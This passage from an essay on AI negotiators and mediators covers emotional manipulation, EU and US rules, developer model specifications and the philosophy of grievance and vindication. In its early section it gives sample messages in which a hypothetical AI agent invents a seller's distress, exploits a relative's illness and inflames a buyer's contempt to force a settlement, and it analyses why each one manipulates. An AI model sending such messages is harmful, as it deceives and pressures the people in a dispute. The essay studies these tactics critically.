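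If the same is true of real disputes, the people most likely to approve of deception are those who feel cheated. The jersey buyer might well think that a crook deserves to be lied to. An agent should ask about specific tactics ("May I tell the seller that you are angry?") and refuse the dishonest ones, instead of treating the buyer's anger as permission.

### Four tests for manipulation

It would be too strict to call a message manipulative whenever the sender chose it for its effect on someone's feelings. People choose apologies and condolences for that reason too. Four questions help to separate acknowledging a feeling from exploiting it:

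1. Is the statement true, including what it implies about anyone's feelings?
2. Does it bear on the decision the person has to make?
3. Would the person object on learning how the sender chose it?
4. Does it work by getting around the person's judgment, for example through panic or guilt out of proportion to the facts?

The second and fourth questions draw partly on the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks they should be. On this view, making a person angry about a real insult need not be manipulation, but making them angrier than the insult deserves is. The third question reflects the view that manipulation is hidden influence, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended in *Online Manipulation* (2019).

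Consider four messages that the jersey buyer might receive after asking for $75 and hearing an offer of $50. The seller's agent writes the first three:

- Acknowledgement: "You wanted a Bryant jersey for your nephew, and another player's arrived. The seller can refund $50 today."
- Invented distress: "The seller has been in tears since your review and may have to close the shop." The agent made this up.
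- A painful truth: "Your nephew may not have long. Is another $25 worth a week of arguing?" The agent chose this after predicting that thoughts of the nephew's death would make the buyer give in.

In the fourth, a mediator rewarded for fast settlements inflames the buyer's grievance: "This seller despises customers like you and will never apologize. Take the $50 and be rid of them."

| Message | True? | Relevant? | Would the buyer object? | Gets around judgment? |
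|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Invented distress | No | To the review, if it were true | Yes | Yes, through pity |
| Painful truth | Yes | Yes, since time matters | Probably | Probably, through dread |
| Inflamed grievance | The mediator is guessing | Partly | Yes | Yes, through contempt |

The invented distress fails on the first question, and a good purpose would not excuse it. If the seller really were in tears, the agent could say so with the seller's permission, but the tears would be a reason for the buyer to reconsider the review, not to accept a smaller refund.

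A painful but true statement is the hardest case. A friend might say the same words to the buyer as good advice, but the seller's agent says them because they hurt, and the seller gains if the buyer gives up. The agent could instead convey the relevant point about time by writing, "If we agree today, you could have a replacement by Friday," provided that is true.

The mediator's message is unusual because it makes the buyer angrier in order to end the dispute. It might even leave the buyer satisfied, because someone has finally agreed with them about the seller. But its contempt for the seller distracts from whether $50 is a fair refund, and the mediator has taken a side. The mediator could have written: "The seller has not offered an apology. You can accept $50 now, or I can ask for one."

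The third question should count only objections to the method, because people may object to any argument that costs them money. A developer could test for this by telling a random sample of customers, after they settle, exactly how the system chose its messages, and offering to reopen their cases. If they accepted far more often than customers who got the same offer without the explanation, the system was probably relying on something that had to stay hidden.

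Warmth can fail these tests as easily as anger can. The shop's agent does no harm by saying "Thank you for sending the photo," but it lies if it says "I'm on your side."

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on these practices. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

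The invented distress is clearly deceptive, but a buyer who loses $25 because of it has probably not suffered significant harm. A regulator might have a stronger case against a marketplace that did this to thousands of people, because the ban also covers harm to groups. An agent that pressured a desperate debtor into an unaffordable repayment plan would come much closer to violating the ban.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition have a larger gap, because they cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. They don't apply to an AI that infers anger from typed words, as all the AI mediators described earlier did. An employer may not use a biometric system of this kind on its staff, except for medical or safety reasons, so an AI mediator that inferred workers' emotions from their voices during a grievance hearing would be illegal. Elsewhere, companies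 may use these systems, but since August 2, 2026 they have had to tell the people exposed to them.

The Act also classifies some AI for alternative dispute resolution as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The category covers systems that help interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A mediator that assesses whether the listing breached the contract could fall under it, but one that only rewrites rude messages probably would not. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027.

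Older consumer law fills some of the gaps. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead or unduly pressure consumers, even if no significant harm results. It specifically bans telling consumers that the trader's livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy, which is close to the invented message about closing the shop. But the directive doesn't protect businesses from consumers. A buyer whose personal agent invents distress to get a bigger refund from a small shop might instead be liable under the ordinary law of fraud.

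### Standards for mediators and lawyers

In the United States, the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution wrote the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). The standards require the parties to make free and informed choices, and a mediator may not undermine those choices to get a higher settlement rate. Mediators must also be impartial, keep private conversations confidential and never knowingly misrepresent a material fact.

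The mediator's message about the despised customer breaks at least two of these rules, because it takes sides and pushes the buyer towards a settlement for the mediator's benefit. But the standards were written for human professionals, who can lose work or a place on a court's list if they break them. A software company that calls its product a mediator may never have agreed to follow them.

Lawyers who negotiate for one side have more freedom. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids them to make false statements of material fact, but under the official comment, a party's price estimates and settlement intentions ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may say that a client will never take less than $75 when the client would take $60. The rule doesn't mention feigned anger, and it would be hard to show that a raised voice is a statement of fact. An AI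 developer who copied this rule would forbid the invented tears but allow most other emotional tactics.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes further than the lawyers' rule. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. These standards are close to the first three of the four tests.

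The constitution also says that when Claude negotiates, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. So an agent built on Claude could keep the buyer's reservation point private, but it shouldn't falsely tell the seller that the buyer is weeping. A company that deploys Claude to talk to customers may restrict what Claude does, but it may not have Claude manipulate those customers against their interests through false urgency or threats.

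The honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts in its own voice, so they don't apply if the buyer asks for help with a furious letter that the buyer will sign and send. Claude has to weigh the letter's possible harm instead, and the constitution has no specific answer for a buyer who isn't really furious.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, mainly protects users. Under it, models shouldn't mislead users or steer them through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. This covers a buyer who complains to a shop's chatbot, because the buyer is the chatbot's user. A seller who gets an email from the buyer's personal agent isn't that agent's user and has to rely on the Spec's broader limits on harming others. OpenAI's usage policies separately forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, but OpenAI can enforce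 this only when it detects a violation.

Neither company's document settles how far an agent may go in choosing true statements for their emotional effect, as with the message about the nephew. The documents also don't bind a business that builds its negotiator on another developer's open-weight model, which the business can retrain to use whatever tactics make the most money.

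## Whether grievance and honor deserve weight

Whether feeling wronged should change what a person receives depends on whether the AI treats the grievance as a forecast, a preference or a claim. Rules against manipulation don't settle this, because they limit how an AI may influence an angry person.

In an imaginary case, a hospital dismisses a nurse after her manager tells colleagues that she left a drug cabinet unlocked. She insists she locked it. To avoid a lawsuit, the hospital offers her a choice between $60,000 with a clause saying it admits nothing, and $40,000 with a signed letter saying that she locked the cabinet and should have kept her job.

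### Managing resentment and answering it

Suppose the hospital's AI negotiator treats her grievance only as a forecast. It estimates that a lawsuit would cost the hospital $80,000 on average, and that the letter would do $15,000 worth of damage to its reputation. It also predicts a 50% chance that she will accept the $60,000 and a 90% chance that she will accept the $40,000 with the letter. The expected costs are:

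- without the letter: 0.5 × 60,000 + 0.5 × 80,000 = $70,000
- with the letter: 0.9 × (40,000 + 15,000) + 0.1 × 80,000 = $57,500

The AI therefore recommends the letter. A fuller forecast would include what happens after she signs, because someone who still feels cheated is more likely to break a promise not to criticize the hospital.

The recommendation looks humane, but it depends on whether the nurse can afford to refuse. If she were behind on her rent and 95% likely to accept $30,000 with no letter, that offer would cost the hospital only $32,500 on average. The AI would recommend it, even though the manager had treated her the same way.

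*Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will by the philosopher Peter Strawson (1963), distinguishes two attitudes that people take towards each other. The first belongs to ordinary relationships, in which people feel gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. The second, which Strawson called the objective attitude, is to step back and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. A person who takes only the objective attitude towards someone can fight or even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

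Strawson thought that resentment expresses a demand for goodwill, which is why people don't resent an accident the way they resent contempt. The hospital answers the nurse's resentment if it shows her that a faulty lock misled the manager, disputes her account with evidence, or admits that the accusation was false. Sending sympathetic messages while waiting for her to run out of money only manages her resentment.

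Strawson thought managing people is sometimes acceptable. People sometimes need the objective attitude to plan a policy or get relief from a difficult relationship, and a negotiator needs some of it to plan an offer. An AI may be unable to resent or forgive anyone, but it can still pass the nurse's accusation to someone at the hospital who can answer it. An AI that only forecasts would pass the accusation on only when answering it would cost less than staying silent.

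### Counting vindication as something people want

An AI that treats the grievance as a preference would give weight to what the nurse wants even if she couldn't cause trouble. The economist John Harsanyi used the term "preference autonomy" for the underlying principle that what is good for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. If the nurse would give up more than $20,000 for the letter, the smaller offer is better for her.

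Harsanyi's work also lies behind a common proposal for AI systems that serve several people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes the proposal, explains that its supporters rely on a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the theorem's assumptions, the system should maximize a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which are numbers that represent their preferences:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

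If a dollar counts equally for the nurse and the hospital, the payment cancels out because the hospital loses whatever she receives, and only the letter changes the total. If the letter costs the hospital $15,000, the total rises by $10,000 when the letter is worth $25,000 to her and falls by $5,000 when it is worth only $10,000. But a dollar probably matters more to an unemployed nurse than to a hospital, and the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

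A mediator can use this approach without working out who left the cabinet open, and the nurse can still prefer the money. The approach also doesn't count a convincing fake as giving people what they want. Harsanyi pointed out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want real respect, not the illusion of it, even if they could never tell the difference. If an AI made the nurse feel vindicated by inventing a story about the manager's punishment, it would not have given her what she wanted.

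However, when the nurse says "I locked it," she is making a factual claim, not describing a taste. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang objects that anyone who counts political opinions this way becomes partly a pollster, asking what people believe instead of what is true. An AI that prices the nurse's complaint at $25,000 without checking the cabinet's electronic log makes a similar mistake.

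### Humiliation as a harm

The log matters most to an AI that weighs the grievance as a claim. In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that humiliation requires a sound reason to consider one's self-respect injured, not just the feeling. In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (1997), Lukes adds that people who claim to be humiliated may be paranoid or strategic, while others with good reason to feel humiliated may find ways to avoid the feeling.

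Philosophers who study recognition explain why humiliation can be a harm in itself. Honneth's *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (1995) builds on the idea that people need recognition from others to form an identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, he thinks people gain self-confidence from loving relationships, self-respect from legal rights, and self-esteem from society's recognition of their accomplishments. A public accusation of carelessness could damage the nurse's self-esteem even if she found another job at the same pay the next day.

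Lukes makes the related point that someone who loses a job because of prejudice suffers from both the loss and the demeaning reason for it. The nurse's case is similar, since the $60,000 can replace her wages but leaves the accusation standing.

*Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* argues that philosophers who explain humiliation through human dignity have moved too far from psychological reality. It defends a more subjective account, in which people can be humiliated without a sound reason to feel that way. If the log showed that the nurse had left the cabinet open, her pain would still be real and the hospital should still treat her considerately, but it would not owe her a letter saying that she had locked it.

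### Where the three positions disagree

The table shows the recommendation that follows from each way of weighing the grievance in three versions of the case. The forecasts are for an AI that acts for the hospital and considers only the hospital's costs.

| Situation | Forecast | Preference | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log supports the nurse, and she insists on the letter | $40,000 and the letter | The letter, if she values it at more than it costs the hospital | The letter and full compensation |
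| The log supports the nurse, but she urgently needs money | $30,000 and no letter | Whichever of the original offers she prefers | The letter and full compensation, unless she chooses to give some of it up |
| The log contradicts the nurse, but she is sincere and furious | $40,000 and the letter | The letter, unless she stops wanting it when she sees the log | No letter |

All three positions favor the letter in the first row but differ on who should pay for it. Under the hospital's offer, the nurse gives up $20,000 to get the truth in writing. If the accusation was false, the hospital already owes her the truth and should bear the cost of admitting it. She may still be wise to take the $40,000, because she could lose in court, and American courts rarely order anyone to apologize.

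The nurse who needs money does worst when the AI only forecasts, because it offers her less the more desperate she is. In the last row, the forecast leads the hospital to sign a false letter because lying is cheaper than a lawsuit. Another hospital might rely on that letter when deciding whether to trust her with drugs, so no AI should help write it, whichever side it represents.

### What retaliation communicates

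The nurse might also turn down both offers and try to hurt the manager. The philosopher Trudy Govier argues in *Forgiveness and Revenge* (2002) that revenge is wrong because it treats another person's suffering as a means to one's own satisfaction. MacLachlan replies in *Hello. My Name is Inigo Montoya* that people who take revenge also want their target to understand something.

In MacLachlan's example, Leah casts the deciding vote to cut off funding for a project belonging to Mateo, a colleague who has bullied her for years. Mateo never learns how she voted, so he doesn't connect his loss with how he treated her. MacLachlan says Leah has retaliated but hasn't taken revenge, because revenge requires the target to know who is hurting him and why.

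Some refusals that look irrational may carry a similar message. By turning down $60,000, the nurse may be telling the hospital that it can't buy its way out of a false accusation. But a refusal without a reason looks like a request for more money, and the hospital may offer $70,000. An AI acting for her could send the reason with the refusal and ask the manager to reply. She might then get her message across without hurting anyone.

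MacLachlan doesn't endorse revenge. People who take revenge give the other side no chance to reply, and they have to believe an oversimplified story. Leah's story would be complicated if she remembered that she had failed to protect younger colleagues from Mateo, or that their employer had unfairly kept him in the same position for ten years. An accusation made during a negotiation is better in this respect because the other side can answer it and fill in what the accuser left out.

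### Should vindictive wishes count?

Harsanyi would leave some preferences out of the sum entirely, including "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice." He based moral duties on general goodwill, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

Without some such filter, the pleasure many people take in cruelty can outweigh the victim's suffering. Imagine that 40 colleagues would each gain 1 point of pleasure from seeing the nurse apologize in front of the whole ward, and that she would lose 30 points. The total favors humiliating her, 40 to 30. Chang discusses a much worse example, in which a Nazi majority wants to be rid of Jews. The philosopher R. M. Hare had argued that no real Nazis wanted this intensely enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that a large enough majority could make up for weaker desires.

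Still, a rule against counting any resentment would exclude too much. Harsanyi himself later remarked that people have good reasons to resent a bad teacher, though not a stranger who has the same accent. The nurse may have good reasons to resent her manager. An AI also can't ignore envy when it predicts whether someone will refuse an unequal offer, even if it gives envy no moral weight.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more useful distinction between personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people should get. Chang would exclude external preferences but keep personal ones, even those that come from moral beliefs. A mediator following Chang would count the nurse's wish to clear her name but not her wish to see the manager lose his pension.

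Her wish to see him demoted is harder to classify, because she may want to protect other nurses or may just want him to suffer. Her AI negotiator could ask whether she would be satisfied if he lost the power to dismiss staff. If so, the negotiator can propose that to the hospital without pursuing his suffering for its own sake.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. But their other preferences still count in full. A supporter of retribution might object that a manager who lied deserves to suffer, so the nurse isn't malicious for wanting him to. Even if that is right, someone should hear the manager's side before deciding what he deserves, and a private negotiation over the nurse's compensation is a poor place to do that.

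### Would sensitive people get more than patient ones?

Suppose the hospital has wrongly dismissed 100 nurses, and its AI adds $10,000 to the offer for any nurse who seems deeply upset. If 20 do, this costs $200,000. Once the others hear about it, they have a reason to become upset or pretend to be, and the cost could reach $1 million. The hospital may then lower its basic offer, leaving nurses who stay calm worse off than before.

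Harsanyi proposed judging a moral rule as if everyone knew about it, because a known rule affects what people expect and how they behave. A bonus for hurt feelings does badly on this test, because parties who know about it can gain by acting hurt. Compensation for a proven wrong does better, since acting hurt doesn't increase it.

But the same wrong harms some people more than others. Under the "eggshell skull" rule in American law, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, although courts are more cautious about emotional harm. The rule doesn't make anyone pay for an injury they weren't responsible for. An AI could work in the same order, first asking whether the hospital wronged the nurse and how much this harmed her, and then whether she wants part of the remedy to be a letter. This way, staying calm wouldn't reduce a nurse's remedy.

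### Honor codes that oppress

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes how honor has supported dueling, foot-binding in China and the killing of women. In 1999 a gunman shot Samia Sarwar dead in her lawyer's office in Lahore, Pakistan. Her family believed the divorce she wanted would dishonor them.

When a woman wants to leave her husband, a mediator that added up preferences could count every relative's shame against her freedom. If it instead weighed only the wrongs done to people, it would give that shame no weight, because she does her relatives no wrong by leaving. It would still need to forecast how they would react, because they might try to kill her.

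Appiah doesn't conclude that people should abandon honor. Reformers in China helped end foot-binding by arguing that it shamed the nation. Families also pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. As with sacred values, people may keep their honor while changing their minds about what it requires.

Some demands for honor are also easier to defend than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how an older idea of honor, based on a person's place in a hierarchy, split into equal respect for everyone and esteem for achievement. The nurse deserves a fair hearing because everyone does, and she deserves esteem for her careful work if the log confirms it. The manager's rank doesn't excuse him from admitting a mistake to a nurse, though he may think it beneath him. An AI mediator can spare him some embarrassment by suggesting that the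 hospital sign the letter, but it shouldn't leave a false accusation in place to protect his pride.

### People with less power, and people outside the talks

A famous surgeon who feels insulted can threaten to take patients to another hospital, while a cleaner with the same complaint may only be able to quit. An AI that considers only how much trouble a grievance is likely to cause will give more weight to the surgeon's.

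Margalit suggests presuming that vulnerable minorities are right about the meaning of gestures directed at them. Lukes finds Margalit's answers to such questions meager and asks how to decide disputed cases. A similar presumption could still be a useful starting point for people with little power. Because the hospital controls the cabinet's log, an AI mediator could treat the nurse's account as credible until the hospital produces the log. The hospital must be able to rebut that account, or the mediator would always side with the weaker party.

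A settlement can also harm people outside it. If the nurse gets her letter in return for silence, the manager may falsely accuse someone else. Her claim against the hospital for the wrong done to her doesn't entitle her to bargain away other people's safety. Her AI negotiator should point out this risk and suggest terms that let her warn colleagues or report the manager to a regulator.

### When a principal prefers vindication to money

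If the nurse chooses the letter, an AI negotiator acting for her should normally accept that. Lawyers have a similar duty under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which require them to follow a client's decision about whether to settle and to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions.

The nurse therefore needs to know what vindication would cost. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning $90,000 in court and would pay $25,000 in legal costs whether she wins or loses. On average, suing would bring her 0.6 × 90,000 − 25,000 = $29,000.

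| Option | Money she can expect | Cost compared with the larger offer |
|---|---|---|
| Settle without the letter | $60,000 | None |
| Settle with the letter | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Sue | $29,000 on average | $31,000, and a long wait |

The AI should also explain what each option would do for her reputation. She may not want to pay $20,000 for a letter that she has to keep secret from future employers. A court victory might not clear her name either, if the judge ruled only that the hospital had failed to follow its own procedures.

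Giving up a lot for the letter doesn't prove that the nurse is choosing badly. Harsanyi mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his final illness because he wanted to think clearly. Harsanyi would respect a choice like that if the person had considered the relevant facts, but not one based on a factual mistake. If the nurse wants the letter because she thinks it will force the hospital to rehire her, the AI should correct her and ask again.

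Harsanyi also warns that people can talk themselves into preferences that seem sophisticated. The nurse might say "It isn't about the money" because it sounds noble, so the AI could suggest that she wait a day before giving up $20,000. It should suggest the same if she accepts the $60,000 in a panic, because questioning only decisions to choose vindication would steer her towards money.

The AI doesn't have to use every method she asks for. The Model Rules forbid lawyers from using means that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden someone. By that standard, the AI could press hard for the letter but should refuse to threaten the manager with gossip about his marriage.

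On the other side, the AI represents the hospital rather than the manager who instructs it. If the manager tells it never to offer a letter, he may be using the hospital's money to protect his own reputation. The AI should then take the decision to someone who has authority to settle and is not involved in the accusation.

### Can a mediator say who was right?

A mediator can judge a grievance without favoring the person who has it. Strawson describes moral indignation as resentment on behalf of someone else, felt by a person whose own interests aren't at stake. An impartial observer could therefore conclude that the manager wronged the nurse, and would say the same if the roles were reversed. But even a fair judgment can make the side it goes against lose trust in the mediator.

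Mediators have long disagreed about whether to take that risk. Lawrence Susskind argued in 1981 that mediators of environmental disputes should take some responsibility for the fairness of the result, including to people outside the talks. Joseph Stulberg replied that mediators who do so give up the neutrality that makes them useful.

Some mediators leave the parties to find their own standards, and others insist on a settlement that meets legal ones. In *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation* (1997), Ellen Waldman described a middle course, in which the mediator explains the relevant law to both sides and then lets them decide whether to follow it.

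An AI mediator could take this last approach with facts as well as law. It could tell both sides that, according to the log, someone locked the cabinet at 9:14 with the nurse's badge. This helps the nurse, but it is neutral in the sense that the mediator would also have reported a log that hurt her case. The AI shouldn't add that the manager lied, since he may have made an honest mistake. If both sides want a verdict, they can ask a separate evaluator who hasn't heard what they told the mediator in confidence.

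Confidences create the hardest problem. Suppose the nurse is about to accept $30,000 when the manager privately tells the AI mediator that he left the cabinet open himself. The mediator promised to keep private conversations confidential, so it can't tell her. It can ask the manager for permission to disclose this. If he refuses, it can withdraw, which the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* allow when a party's conduct makes a proper mediation impossible.

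Even withdrawing at that moment might hint at the secret, and so would suddenly urging the nurse to look at the log. A developer can reduce this risk by having the mediator ask for the relevant records at the start of every case. The nurse would then see the log before anyone confessed, and the request would reveal nothing about what the manager had said.
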